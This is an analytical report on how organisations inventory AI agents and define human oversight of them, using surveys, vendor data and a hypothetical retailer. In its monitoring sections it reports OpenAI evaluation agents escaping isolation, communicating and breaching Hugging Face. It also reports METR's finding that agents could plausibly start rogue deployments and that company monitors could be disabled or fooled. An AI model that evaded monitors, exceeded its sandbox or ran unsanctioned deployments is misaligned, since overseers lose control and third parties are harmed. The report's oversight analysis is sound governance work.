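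The study also reports that 74 percent depend primarily on human evaluation, which is a stronger claim than the question supports. Only 31 respondents answered, and they could select several methods, so the figure means that about 23 systems used human evaluation, often alongside other methods. A language model judged outputs in 52 percent of cases, and 42 percent used fixed rules. The question asked how teams check that an agent's outputs are correct, during development as well as in use, so a team could truthfully select human evaluation if experts had marked the agent's answers before launch and nobody had reviewed any since.

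The interviews give a better view of how oversight works in practice. In one company, an agent recommends fixes for failing computer systems and engineers carry them out. Another company's agent can only read from live systems and writes bug reports for engineers to review. Two teams have a language model score its confidence in each answer. Answers that score below a threshold go to experts, who also check a random sample of those above it. This is a form of escalation, and the random sample can reveal whether the threshold lets bad answers through.

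Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also limited their agents to predefined workflows, in which people had fixed the sequence of tasks. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated test environment. According to the researchers, teams accept these limits because they can't otherwise make agents reliable enough.

The sample can't show how common these practices are among agents in general. The researchers recruited through a conference, a meetup, an online course, social media and their own professional contacts, and they caution against reading the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. They also set out to study successful deployments, and teams that look after their agents are more likely to volunteer than teams that neglect them. The project received gifts from Amazon, Google, IBM, SAP and other companies, several of which sell agent products,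 and some of the researchers work at IBM. It is reasonable to conclude that short runs and human checking were common among engaged teams in 2025, but not that 68 percent of all agents worked this way.

Where companies appear to use agents also depends on whether one counts systems or tool calls. Respondents could choose more than one field, and 48 percent chose technology, 44 percent finance and banking, and 42 percent corporate services. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* bases its claim on Anthropic's finding that nearly half of tool calls come from software engineering. That share doesn't show that agents are rare in other fields, because a bank's agent might finish a case in three calls while a coding agent makes hundreds.

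### OpenAI's monitoring and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's figure of 99.9 percent concerns a different control. After each internal coding session, a language model reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning the agent writes out as it works) for signs that the agent evaded restrictions or otherwise misbehaved. People review the more serious cases. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level.

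The 99.9 percent figure therefore measures coverage by automated review afterwards. Far fewer sessions reached a person this way. Even out of ten million sessions, 1,000 would be 0.01 percent, and OpenAI reported a larger total. Automated screening may be a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it doesn't mean anyone could have stopped 99.9 percent of the sessions while they were running.

The figure also covered only coding. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

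The monitoring did not cover those agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Its technical report adds that OpenAI had focused the monitoring on internal coding rather than on research work. The 99.9 percent figure could therefore have been accurate on the day of the attack.

It is unclear whether coverage was still that high by then. In August, OpenAI said its earlier monitoring covered "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use. That phrase could describe 99.9 percent, but it would be oddly weak. Coverage may have fallen since March, or the August statement may include more kinds of coding agent.

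METR did not confirm OpenAI's account of the monitoring, including its statement that the monitors did not run. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside its scope. There is little reason to doubt OpenAI's statement, since it is embarrassing to the company.

The incident also shows a weakness in counting only agents in production. OpenAI was testing these agents, so a coverage figure for production agents would correctly exclude them, yet they changed another company's live systems. OpenAI was also running them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the agents could do. A deployer that tests agents this way should report their coverage separately instead of omitting them.

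A security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the run did not need to stop. An internal team had also noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp the significance of the agents' communication. In a simple count, the evaluation would have both monitoring and an escalation route because an alert reached a person, even though nobody stopped the run in response.

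OpenAI has since promised wider coverage:

- **Training and evaluation.** Monitoring of the chain of thought is now a requirement for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.
- **Astra-class models.** For this more capable group, the requirement extends to all use with tools.
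- **The longer-term goal.** OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools.

OpenAI has also tightened its rules for responding to alerts. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

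Some of these commitments are requirements already in force, and others are plans. OpenAI gave no new percentage for coverage. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate knowing what the agents had done. The 30-minute rule may prove at least as important as the extra monitoring, because in June the alert arrived in time but the run continued.

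### METR's review of four AI companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR examined how AI companies monitor their own agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about monitoring. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust against the companies' security measures.

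The conclusion in METR's executive summary implies that human review of agent activity was incomplete. If people had promptly examined everything the agents did, the agents would have had little opportunity to run without anyone knowing. The summary doesn't give the share of activity that people reviewed.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the companies' automated monitors caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic, and playing the part of an AI model, did both with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, much as they can read an agent's chain of thought. METR therefore thinks that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

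The terms of the review probably favored the companies. Each could redact private information and withdraw without public notice. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for this work, though companies provide access and computing credits.

The findings don't transfer directly to a bank or a retailer. Its agents may do less ambitious tasks, but the company can rarely inspect a model's raw reasoning and may have no staff who specialize in monitoring agents.

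### Public registers

Government registers could provide evidence that doesn't come from vendors or executives. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI use cases, and UK public bodies that follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard describe how people oversee the tools they use. But the registers list uses or tools rather than agents, so a model that scores tax returns for fraud can appear beside an agent that sends letters to taxpayers.

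Each entry is also the agency's own description, so at most it is evidence of defined oversight. An analyst could still count how many of the entries that describe agents name a form of human oversight. No such figure appears to have become standard, but others could check it against the same public records.

### How the high and low figures can both be true

Much of the gap between these figures and the surveys could come from counting different units. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, each has two coding agents and eight other agents. Each coding agent takes 3,500 actions a month with a developer involved, and each of the others takes 375. Only ten companies have anyone overseeing the other eight agents.

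| What the figure counts | Calculation | Share with a person involved |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 730,000 of 1,000,000 | 73% |
| Agents | 280 of 1,000 | 28% |
| Companies with a person for every agent | 10 of 100 | 10% |

The numbers in the table are invented to match Anthropic's 73 percent. They show only that a high share of actions can have human oversight even when the share of agents with an overseer is low and the share of companies is even lower. The table is not an estimate of how many real agents have an overseer.

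The standards also differ. Anthropic counted any apparent human involvement, whereas EY required monitoring, detection and recovery together for its 6 percent figure. A developer who watches a coding agent meets Anthropic's standard even if the employer cannot undo the agent's mistakes.

Each source of the figures also misses different information. A model provider's records include calls made by agents that a surveyed executive has never heard of, but the provider can't see who in the company is responsible for each agent. Builders know their own system well but may know little about systems in other departments.

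Commercial interests may widen the gap, because companies that sell agents benefit when coverage looks high, unlike the survey sponsors, which sell controls. Anthropic's interest is no reason to dismiss its figures, since it published limitations that weaken them. But the 73 percent share with a human in the loop could differ if coding agents were excluded or if only irreversible actions were counted.

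An organization can answer both questions for itself if it can match each logged action to a particular agent and each agent to a responsible person. That requires a reliable list of the agents in use.

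## Counting the agents in use

An inventory is a list of all the agents an organization uses, with the owner, purpose and permissions of each. Every coverage figure depends on this list, because an agent missing from it is also missing from the total, and probably nobody oversees that agent. The organization should decide what counts as one agent before it compiles the inventory, since different definitions can produce very different totals.

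### What counts as one agent

For measuring coverage, it makes sense to count one agent for each combination of purpose, tools, permissions and owner. This follows from Zhu and Cai's view of an agent as a configured system rather than a model. Copies count as one agent only if they match on all four.

Microsoft, which sells software for building and managing agents, uses another unit for agents on employees' computers. According to Microsoft's *Local agent discovery overview*, its Defender security software counts one agent for each combination of user, device and agent type. Defender counts one agent if one person runs the coding agent Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, and 500 if 500 people run it on their own laptops. This unit helps a security team find the right laptop, but in a coverage figure one popular program could outweigh all the others combined.

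Suppose 500 of the retailer's employees use the same template for an agent that updates supplier orders. If every copy works through one account with the same permissions, the copies count as one agent with 500 users. But if each copy has its user's access, the 20 copies in the finance department might be able to change suppliers' bank details while the other 480 cannot. The retailer should then make two entries and record the number of copies in each. With nine other agents in use, it has 11 agents by this rule and 509 if it counts every copy. An employee who adds a new tool to a copy creates another agent.

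An agent that divides a job among temporary sub-agents can remain one entry, as long as the sub-agents use only its permissions and stop when the job ends. A sub-agent needs its own entry if it has separate credentials or keeps running. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe how an agent can create a sub-agent that keeps running, by writing and scheduling a script that calls a language model and goes on acting without anyone starting it. They know of no measurement of how often this happens.

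Agents inside purchased software also count, because the buyer is the deployer. A supplier may add an agent to a product the retailer already uses, and an administrator can switch it on without buying anything. The agent belongs in the inventory from the moment it can act on the retailer's systems. If one product contains two agents, one that edits customer records and one that grants discounts, each needs its own entry.

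A paused pilot doesn't count toward the production total, but it should remain in the inventory, marked as paused, until someone revokes its credentials, because a forgotten scheduled job or an intruder could still use them. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey of IT and security professionals, found that only 21 percent had a formal process for decommissioning agents and 19 percent were highly confident that they fully retired them.

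### Where to look for agents

Credential records are a good place to start, because an agent needs access to change an order or make a payment. These records list the accounts, keys and access grants that let software into a company's systems, and they also reveal agents from paused pilots. But many agents work through an employee's own login, so their actions look like the employee's. Shared accounts also hide agents, because the records show only one account even if three agents use it. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of security chiefs, 21 percent of organizations used shared credentials or broad service accounts to govern agents' access.

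Network logs can reveal agents that use an employee's login, since most agents have to contact a model provider. Canale and Soulis point out several gaps:

- The logs show that a computer contacted the provider but not which program did, so an unapproved script looks the same as an approved application.
- Laptops outside the company network may not appear.
- A model that runs on the laptop itself sends no outside traffic.

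Logs from a company's own AI systems are more specific, because they can link each call to a particular system. *AI Trust OS* (2026), a proposed governance design, regularly compares these logs with the register. If a system has no entry, the software creates one marked as pending review and asks an administrator to register it properly. This works only for systems that send logs to the logging software, which an analyst's home-made script probably doesn't do.

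Scanning employees' computers can find some of those scripts. Canale and Soulis built an open-source scanner for Windows that looks for programs connected to known AI services and checks whether they also run commands. They tested it on 12 artificial agents and three lookalikes, which behaved exactly like agents but contacted a service unrelated to AI. The scanner found every agent in most runs and flagged none of the lookalikes, while two simpler rules based only on behavior flagged all three. The test is weak evidence that the scanner would be accurate across a whole company, because the researchers used one workstation and had corrected two of the scanner's rules after earlier runs of the same test.

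Scanners can also miss agents because of timing. A single scan detected an intermittently active agent only about one time in three. If such an agent is in use all day and hourly scans are independent, all eight scans in a working day will miss it about 4 percent of the time (⅔ to the eighth power). They would nearly always miss a script that runs for ten seconds a week.

Commercial scanners often search for named products. Microsoft lists more than 20 agents that Defender can discover on Windows and Mac computers. A home-made agent is not on such a list and usually has no product name or installation record to search for.

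Billing records show which AI services a company pays for, including subscriptions that employees claim as expenses. But one invoice may cover dozens of agents, an agent that comes free with existing software adds no new charge, and free tools don't appear. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which employees who used AI for work relied more on free public tools (70 percent) than on tools from their employer (42 percent). Those figures are for AI tools in general, so the shares for agents could differ.

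The platforms staff use to build agents usually keep a registry, which gives more detail than an invoice. Microsoft's inventory combines agents built with its own products, agents on some other companies' cloud platforms, and those that Defender finds on computers. Such lists can miss agents on platforms they aren't connected to. *Agent 365*, published in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator in May 2026, reported that the links to Amazon's and Google's agent platforms were still in preview. A company that builds agents on several platforms may therefore have to merge the registries itself.

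Staff can explain what an agent is for and who relies on it, which technical records rarely show. But some people will hide what they use. In the 2025 survey, 61 percent avoided revealing their use of AI, and 44 percent admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's rules. Others won't realize they have anything to declare, because building a workflow can feel like making a shortcut (Cloud Security Alliance, *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, 2026). An organization will probably find more agents if it asks teams which tasks now run without them, and promises that nobody will be punished for answering, than if it asks who uses AI agents.

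An organization with little time should probably begin looking for agents in its internal automation and scripting tools. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 51 percent of respondents named these as a place where unexpected agents appeared, and 47 percent named language-model platforms. Purchased online software and developers' own workflows came next, at 40 percent each. These percentages partly reflect where security teams looked, so a low figure for another place wouldn't mean it has few agents.

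### What each entry should contain

An entry should let someone who has never heard of the agent find it, understand what it can do and reach the people responsible. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Name, version and supplier | Refund agent, version 3, rented from a software firm |
| Purpose | Settles refund claims for online orders |
| Owner | A named manager in customer service |
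| Status | In production since March |
| Location and copies | Supplier's cloud; one copy, no sub-agents |
| Credentials | One service account, whose key expires in December |
| Permissions | Reads orders and pays refunds up to 200 dollars without approval |
| Overseer and escalation contact | A named approver and a named employee on call |
| Controls and level of proof | Limit enforced in the payment system; last test in June |
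| Sources and dates | Credential records and billing; last active yesterday; owner confirmed the entry on 1 September |

Automatic discovery can fill in only part of an agent inventory. Microsoft's *Discover local AI agents* lists the details Defender collects, including the agent's name and version, its device and user, and the dates Defender first detected it and last updated the entry. Defender also records whether the agent approves its own actions automatically, which helps in checking an approval control. These details don't establish why the agent exists or who should stop it, since the person whose laptop it runs on may not be the agent's owner.

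Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a report on AI security, recommends that organizations know which agents exist, who owns them, what systems and data they touch, and how they behave. Logs don't show who owns an agent, so someone has to decide. If nobody has accepted responsibility for an agent, the owner field in the inventory should stay empty. Entering the department head by default would make the inventory look complete and hide that nobody is looking after the agent.

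The confirmation date matters because entries become outdated as agents gain tools and owners change jobs. The list of sources also helps estimate how many agents the inventory is missing.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

When two sources each list some of the agents, the overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many agents are on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

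In a hypothetical company, credential records list 100 agents, staff declare 60, and 40 are in both groups.

| | Declared by staff | Not declared |
|---|---|---|
| In credential records | 40 | 60 |
| Not in credential records | 20 | Unknown |

The company knows of 120 agents (100 + 60 − 40). Staff declared 40 of the 100 agents in the credential records, or 40 percent. If they declared the same share of all agents, then the 60 they declared are 40 percent of the total:

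estimated number of agents = 100 × 60 ÷ 40 = 150

About 30 agents are therefore missing from both sources. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the 95 percent range for the total is roughly 130 to 170 agents because of chance alone.

The main assumption is that the two sources are independent, meaning that staff are as likely to declare an agent that is in the credential records as one that isn't. But agents that are easy to find in one source are often easy to find in another. An approved agent has its own account and staff have no reason to hide it, while a script that someone runs under their own login has no account of its own and its author may prefer not to mention it.

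If staff are more likely to declare agents that appear in the credential records, the overlap is larger than it would be by chance, and the estimate is too low. Suppose that 200 agents exist. Staff declared 40 of the 100 in the credential records but only 20 of the 100 outside them. The formula gives 60 × 100 ÷ 40 = 150, so it misses 50 agents.

The estimate can also be too high. If one source covers mainly laptops and the other mainly cloud platforms, few agents can appear in both. An overlap of 10 instead of 40 raises the estimate from 150 to 600. The same agent may also have different names in the two sources, and if the company misses 10 of the 40 matches, the estimate rises from 150 to 200. Mistaking ordinary scripts for agents can inflate it too.

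Once someone has checked the matches, underestimation is probably the bigger risk, because home-made and hidden agents tend to be missing from several sources at once. This means 150 is not an upper limit. Choosing sources that work in different ways reduces the problem, as does making separate estimates for laptops, cloud platforms and purchased software.

A thorough search of one department provides a check that doesn't depend on the formula. If the inventory lists 8 agents there and the search finds 12, the inventory lacks a third of that department's agents. Other departments may be better or worse. The company should report both totals, 120 known and about 150 estimated, because nobody can assign an overseer to an agent that hasn't been identified.

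### What surveys and Microsoft's records show about unknown agents

A company that can't estimate the share of agents missing from its count may want to borrow a published figure, but the best-known ones don't measure that share. The title of Cloud Security Alliance's *Survey Reveals 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) overstates the survey's finding. In January 2026, 82 percent of 418 respondents said their organization had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT staff hadn't known about. Half of them, 41 percent of all respondents, said this had happened more than once.

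The survey counted companies that had discovered at least one previously unknown agent or workflow, which doesn't show how many agents are still unknown. A company that missed one agent in a thousand counted the same as one that missed half, and a company that found none may not have looked. "Workflow" may also include automation that isn't an agent. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The result is good evidence that incomplete inventories are common, but it doesn't show how incomplete they are.

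In the same survey, 68 percent reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, so at least half of the respondents must have given both answers (82 + 68 − 100). The two answers can be consistent, because a security team that finds an unregistered agent might reasonably conclude that its search methods work. The Cloud Security Alliance, however, treats them as a contradiction.

Okta asked a stricter question and got a lower figure. Of 306 security chiefs and other senior security executives, 47 percent were confident that they could identify *all* the agents in their organization, and fewer than 30 percent strongly agreed. Okta sells identity software for agents, and 58 percent of the respondents came from Britain or Japan. The survey measured confidence rather than accuracy, so some of the 47 percent may be wrong, and some of the others may have a nearly complete list. EMA also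 reported 47 percent, but for organizations without a reliable inventory.

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* reports, based on usage records, that more than 80 percent of the 500 largest US companies had active agents built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, two Microsoft products. An agent was active if it was in production and had at least one exchange with a user, or one run on its own, during the last 28 days of November 2025. The figure excludes agents built with other products, so the true share of these companies with active agents, by the same definition, could be higher but not lower.

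The definition is broad. An assistant that answered one question about holiday leave would qualify even if it couldn't take any action, while an agent that only prepares the annual accounts might not. The records also don't show whether the companies' security teams knew about the agents.

The same page reports that 29 percent of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work. Microsoft took that figure from a July 2025 survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, who are not a representative sample of employees.

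Later figures from Microsoft show rapid growth. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) found 15 times as many active agents in its Microsoft 365 products as a year earlier, and 18 times as many in large enterprises. The report gives no starting number, so a typical company could have gone from 2 agents to 30 or from 200 to 3,000. Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (November 2026) reported Microsoft's statement that its management platform, Agent 365, held more than 50 million agents. Like the retailer's count of 11 or 509 agents, this total depends heavily on the counting rule. It also covers only agents the platform already lists, so it can't show how many are missing.

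The closest figure to the share of agents that organizations miss comes from a vendor's study of its own customers. Canale and Soulis cite the study, in which security teams could see roughly a third of the AI in use at their organizations. The study covered other AI as well as agents, and companies that buy discovery software may have worse visibility than most. Still, if the company in the illustration could see only a third of its agents, its 120 known agents would mean a total of 360 rather than 150.

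## Defining human oversight for each agent

An inventory can list an overseer for every agent without specifying what that person sees or can stop. The deployer should specify this for each kind of action, because one agent may take both harmless and harmful actions. For example, the retailer's refund agent looks up orders, writes to customers and pays out money. If a person had to approve every action, they would spend most of the day approving order lookups.

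### Five kinds of oversight

A person can approve single actions or a whole plan, supervise the agent as it works, or review finished work, either in batches or case by case when something looks unusual.

| Kind | What the person sees | What the person can still prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One proposed action | That action | The agent waits, and someone decides every case |
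| Approval of a plan | The intended steps, before the first one | Any harm that is visible in the plan | One decision per job, but a longer one |
| Supervision | Actions as they happen | The rest of a series, and any action slow enough to stop | Someone's attention for as long as the agent runs |
| Review of exceptions | Cases that a rule or monitor picks out | The action, if the system holds it for review; otherwise only a repeat | Few decisions, plus the work of maintaining the rule |
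| Batch review | A set or sample of finished actions | Repeats, and effects that someone can still reverse | A fixed amount of time each day or week |

Having a person approve each action offers the most protection in theory, but it works only if the request contains enough information to judge the action. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital-technology regulator, recommends short requests that make the risk clear instead of long logs. For high-risk actions, the approver might also have to give a written reason. The approver of a 300-dollar refund, for example, would need to see the claim, the courier's record and the customer's earlier refunds, because a button labeled "Approve 300 dollars?" provides almost no basis for a decision.

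One approval can also cover many actions. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without approval. A developer's approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. If a developer permanently approves a command on Monday and the agent runs it 400 times by Friday, a log could record 400 approved actions even though the developer reviewed the command only once. CodeBuddy can ask again when a later command looks suspicious, which reduces the risk, but the log could still count the other runs as approved.

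Plan approval suits jobs whose steps need to be judged together, such as moving 5,000 customer records to a new database, because each step may look harmless on its own even if the order is wrong. IMDA suggests letting the approver edit the plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. IMDA also warns that agents can deviate from their plans, so plan approval needs software that compares the agent's actions with the plan and pauses the agent when they differ.

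Supervision works only while someone is watching the agent. OpenAI gave Operator, an agent that used websites for people, a "watch mode" that required the user's active attention on sensitive sites such as email. Few companies could pay someone to watch an agent that runs all day, so they tend to review exceptions instead, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median, one of IMDA's examples. A rule like this finds unusual cases but misses harmful ones that look ordinary, such as a false claim for 199 dollars.

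Batch review can find those, though a small sample often won't. Of the refund agent's 1,000 monthly refunds, 940 are for 200 dollars or less and go out without approval. Suppose 19 of them, or 2 percent, are wrong. An employee who checks 50 of the 940 at random has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones. The other 18 or so would probably go unnoticed unless finding the first led to a wider search.

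### Choosing by harm, reversibility and speed

The choice depends mainly on how much harm an action can do, whether anyone can undo it, and how soon it takes effect. Oversight after the agent has acted can still prevent harm if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop or reverse < time until the effect is final

If the bank settles the retailer's refunds at midnight, an employee who reviews them at five in the afternoon can cancel the bad ones. If refunds settle within seconds, the employee can only find the losses afterward. Emails to customers also can't be stopped by a later review, because they take effect as soon as they are sent.

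Small actions can also add up before anyone reacts, as with the ring of 199-dollar claims described earlier. If the agent pays 20 such claims a minute and the supervisor needs ten minutes to stop it, the loss is 199 × 20 × 10 = 39,800 dollars. Halving the supervisor's response time would halve the loss. A cap of 5,000 dollars a day would save more and would also work at night.

For the retailer, the choices might look like this:

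| Action | Possible harm | Can anyone undo it? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a 12-dollar refund | Small | Until settlement | Batch review, with a daily cap |
| Pay a 300-dollar refund | Moderate | Until settlement | Approval of each refund |
| Reorganize the product catalog | Moderate | Yes, from a backup | Approval of the plan, then supervision |
| Cancel orders that look fraudulent | Moderate, if the customer is honest | Usually, within a day | Review of exceptions, such as orders from regular customers |
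| Change a supplier's bank details | Large | Until the next payment | Approval of each change |
| Email every customer | Large | No | Approval of the text and the recipient list |

IMDA proposes human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and anything the user has chosen to approve personally. The irreversible category is too broad if read literally. IMDA's examples include sending communications and making payments, so a person would have to approve every reply to a customer and every $12 refund. Elsewhere, the framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which is closer to what the retailer does. A sensible rule would require approval when an action is both hard to reverse and harmful enough to matter.

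Waiting for a person can also cause harm. An agent that detects a stolen card has to act within seconds, because the thief can keep using the card while the agent waits for approval. The bank could let the agent freeze the card, which staff can reverse in a minute, and require approval before anyone closes the account. An agent shouldn't have permission to take an action that is too harmful to leave unsupervised if it happens too fast for a person to step in.

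Some financial firms are trying automated checks for fast actions. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a white paper that Singapore's central bank published with banks and technology firms in July. The white paper proposes checkpoints that, before each action goes ahead, check it against the agent's mandate and risk limits and record it. The participants have tested the design in payments, wealth management and other areas. Such a checkpoint could be a strong control, but a company shouldn't count it as human approval because software makes the decision.

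### Gartner's autonomy levels

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, sorts agents into four levels and recommends stricter controls at each.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Main controls that the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read defined data and answer the user who asked | Use the answer | Limited data access, login checks, usage logs, basic tests |
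| 2. Advise | Draft or recommend, without changing any system | Review every output and carry out the action themselves | Accuracy tests, and training in how far to rely on the agent |
| 3. Act with approval | Change data or settings and send messages, after consent to every action | Approve each action | Security tests, an approval process with records, a plan for incidents |
| 4. Act autonomously | Act alone within set limits | Review exceptions, logs and overall results | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, rapid reversal, automatic shutoff, a clear owner |

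Gartner argues against applying the same controls to all agents, because strict rules slow down simple agents and lead staff to build their own without telling anyone, while loose rules let more autonomous agents do damage. If the retailer required a security review and a named approver for an agent that summarizes meetings, for example, employees might paste their notes into a free tool instead. If it applied the meeting agent's light rules to the refund agent, a 3,000-dollar refund would go out without anyone approving it.

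The argument is plausible, and it would help explain why inventories miss so many home-made agents. But Gartner's announcement includes no data on how often either failure happens. Shiva Varma, the Gartner analyst behind it, told the trade publication CIO Dive that many organizations have either no agent governance or a blanket policy. That is an impression from contact with companies, and Gartner sells them advice.

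The levels are a useful first way to sort systems, but they complicate measuring coverage in two ways. First, many systems at levels 1 and 2 can't change anything, so they are not agents as defined here. Because a person carries out every action a level 2 system suggests, a company could raise its reported share of agents under human approval by counting drafting assistants as agents. Second, a single agent can belong to two levels. The refund agent acts autonomously up to 200 dollars and needs approval above that. Classifying it as level 3 would overstate its oversight, while classifying it as level 4 would leave out the approval step.

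Gartner warns that organizations often confuse an agent's ability to act with the access they give it. IMDA similarly distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the systems and actions open to it. A deployer can adjust the two separately. The retailer could let one agent rearrange the warehouse schedule without approval because it can access nothing else, but require approval for every step taken by an agent that can access the payroll.

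Gartner also forecasts that by 2027, 40 percent of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents in production. Demoting an agent means reducing its autonomy, for instance from level 4 to level 3. Gartner doesn't explain in the announcement how it arrived at the forecast or whether "enterprises" includes those without any autonomous agents. CIO Dive reported the forecast as 40 percent of companies decommissioning agents, leaving out demotion, which is milder and probably more common.

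The forecast is about enterprises, so a firm that demotes one agent out of 500 would count. Even if the forecast proves right, it wouldn't show that 40 percent of agents had failed. Some demotions would show that oversight works, even if late, because the company noticed a problem and brought back an approver.

### The Singapore principle: autonomy that an agent earns

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to a published consensus with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. An accompanying report lists ten principles for managing agents, the last of which is human oversight. Under this principle, people should make decisions at defined points, which the deployer chooses based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The principle allows approval, supervision, batch review and oversight with help from other AI systems, on the grounds that nobody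 can approve every step of a long task.

The Singapore principle is close to Gartner's view that controls should match the agent. The main difference is that Gartner's levels describe an agent's current permissions, while the principle also covers how they should change. A deployer can relax the approval requirements if an agent proves reliable, so greater autonomy depends on the agent's record and is not the default.

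The principle doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, but a rough calculation helps. If an approver finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 30 clean refunds above the limit, the error rate could still be as high as 10 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the retailer would need 300 clean refunds in a row, which takes five months at 60 a month. This assumes that the approver would have caught any errors, which the retailer should test separately. A change to the agent's configuration, such as a new model or an added tool, could change its behavior, so the count should then start again.

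A low error rate may justify removing approval for some actions but not others. If an agent makes errors in 1 percent of 300-dollar refunds, the retailer loses an average of about 3 dollars per refund, possibly less than the approver's time costs. With the same error rate on changes to suppliers' bank details, the retailer might send a 200,000-dollar payment to a thief.

The Singapore report draws on leading AI companies' accounts of their own methods. It finds that several firms independently built similar arrangements, in which an agent pauses, gives a person information and continues after the person's decision is recorded. This agreement among firms that sell agents shows that the design is practical, but it is weaker evidence that the people involved make good decisions. The report also notes that some companies already see signs of strain.

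### What a written definition must contain

For an agent to count as having defined oversight, its deployer should be able to produce a document with seven items. Here is an invented example for the refund agent:

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Named overseer | Ana Ruiz, refunds manager |
| Powers | Approve, change or reject a refund; cancel one before settlement; suspend the agent |
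| Information shown | The claim, the order, the courier's record, the customer's refunds over the past year and the agent's reason for paying |
| Actions that need consent | Any refund that brings the total for one order above 200 dollars; each consent covers one refund |
| Limits | No more than 5,000 dollars a day in total; no access to suppliers' accounts |
| Deputy | Tom Okafor, at night and during holidays; if neither answers, the refund stays unpaid |
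| Review date | 31 January, or earlier if the model, tools or permissions change |

The statement "A human is in the loop for all significant refunds" would be true even if a support worker just received a weekly report, or if the approver had no way to reject a refund. An auditor couldn't show that it was false, because it doesn't specify who the human is, what amount is significant or what that person can do. If this is the only description of an agent's oversight, the agent should count as having no defined oversight.

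The overseer must be an individual, because members of a team can each assume that a colleague is watching. The overseer may not be the agent's owner. According to IMDA, the owner of a report-drafting system at PwC Singapore is responsible for ensuring suitable oversight, while subject specialists review and approve the drafts. Both roles are necessary there, and a definition that named only the owner would leave out the reviewers.

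The overseer also needs enough time. At three minutes each, 60 refunds a month take three hours. If Ana Ruiz were named overseer of 40 similar agents, she would need 120 hours, most of her working month. A deployer can catch this in advance by sorting the inventory by overseer and adding up the expected decisions.

What an overseer sees can limit what they can decide. X0PA, a recruitment software firm that IMDA also describes, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection and shows users the scores and reasons behind its agents' rankings. But a recruiter who looks at only the top 20 candidates can reject a poor one and can't shortlist a good one ranked 30th. The definition of oversight should therefore cover any cases the agent filters out before the overseer sees them.

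The deputy matters because no overseer is always available. IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable or when the agent tries something that no approval policy covers. The default should depend on the harm that waiting would cause, since an unpaid refund can wait until morning but the stolen card from the earlier example can't.

KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), a guide for company boards, has a shorter test. It covers whether someone is accountable for supervising each system, whether the triggers for escalation are clear, and whether the company has identified and tested its ways to override and shut down the agent. These questions are reasonable, though KPMG sells audits and advice on these subjects. The guide also recommends that any move from approval to supervision be intentional. A dated definition with a review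 history would show whether somebody decided to drop an approval step or the step fell out of use.

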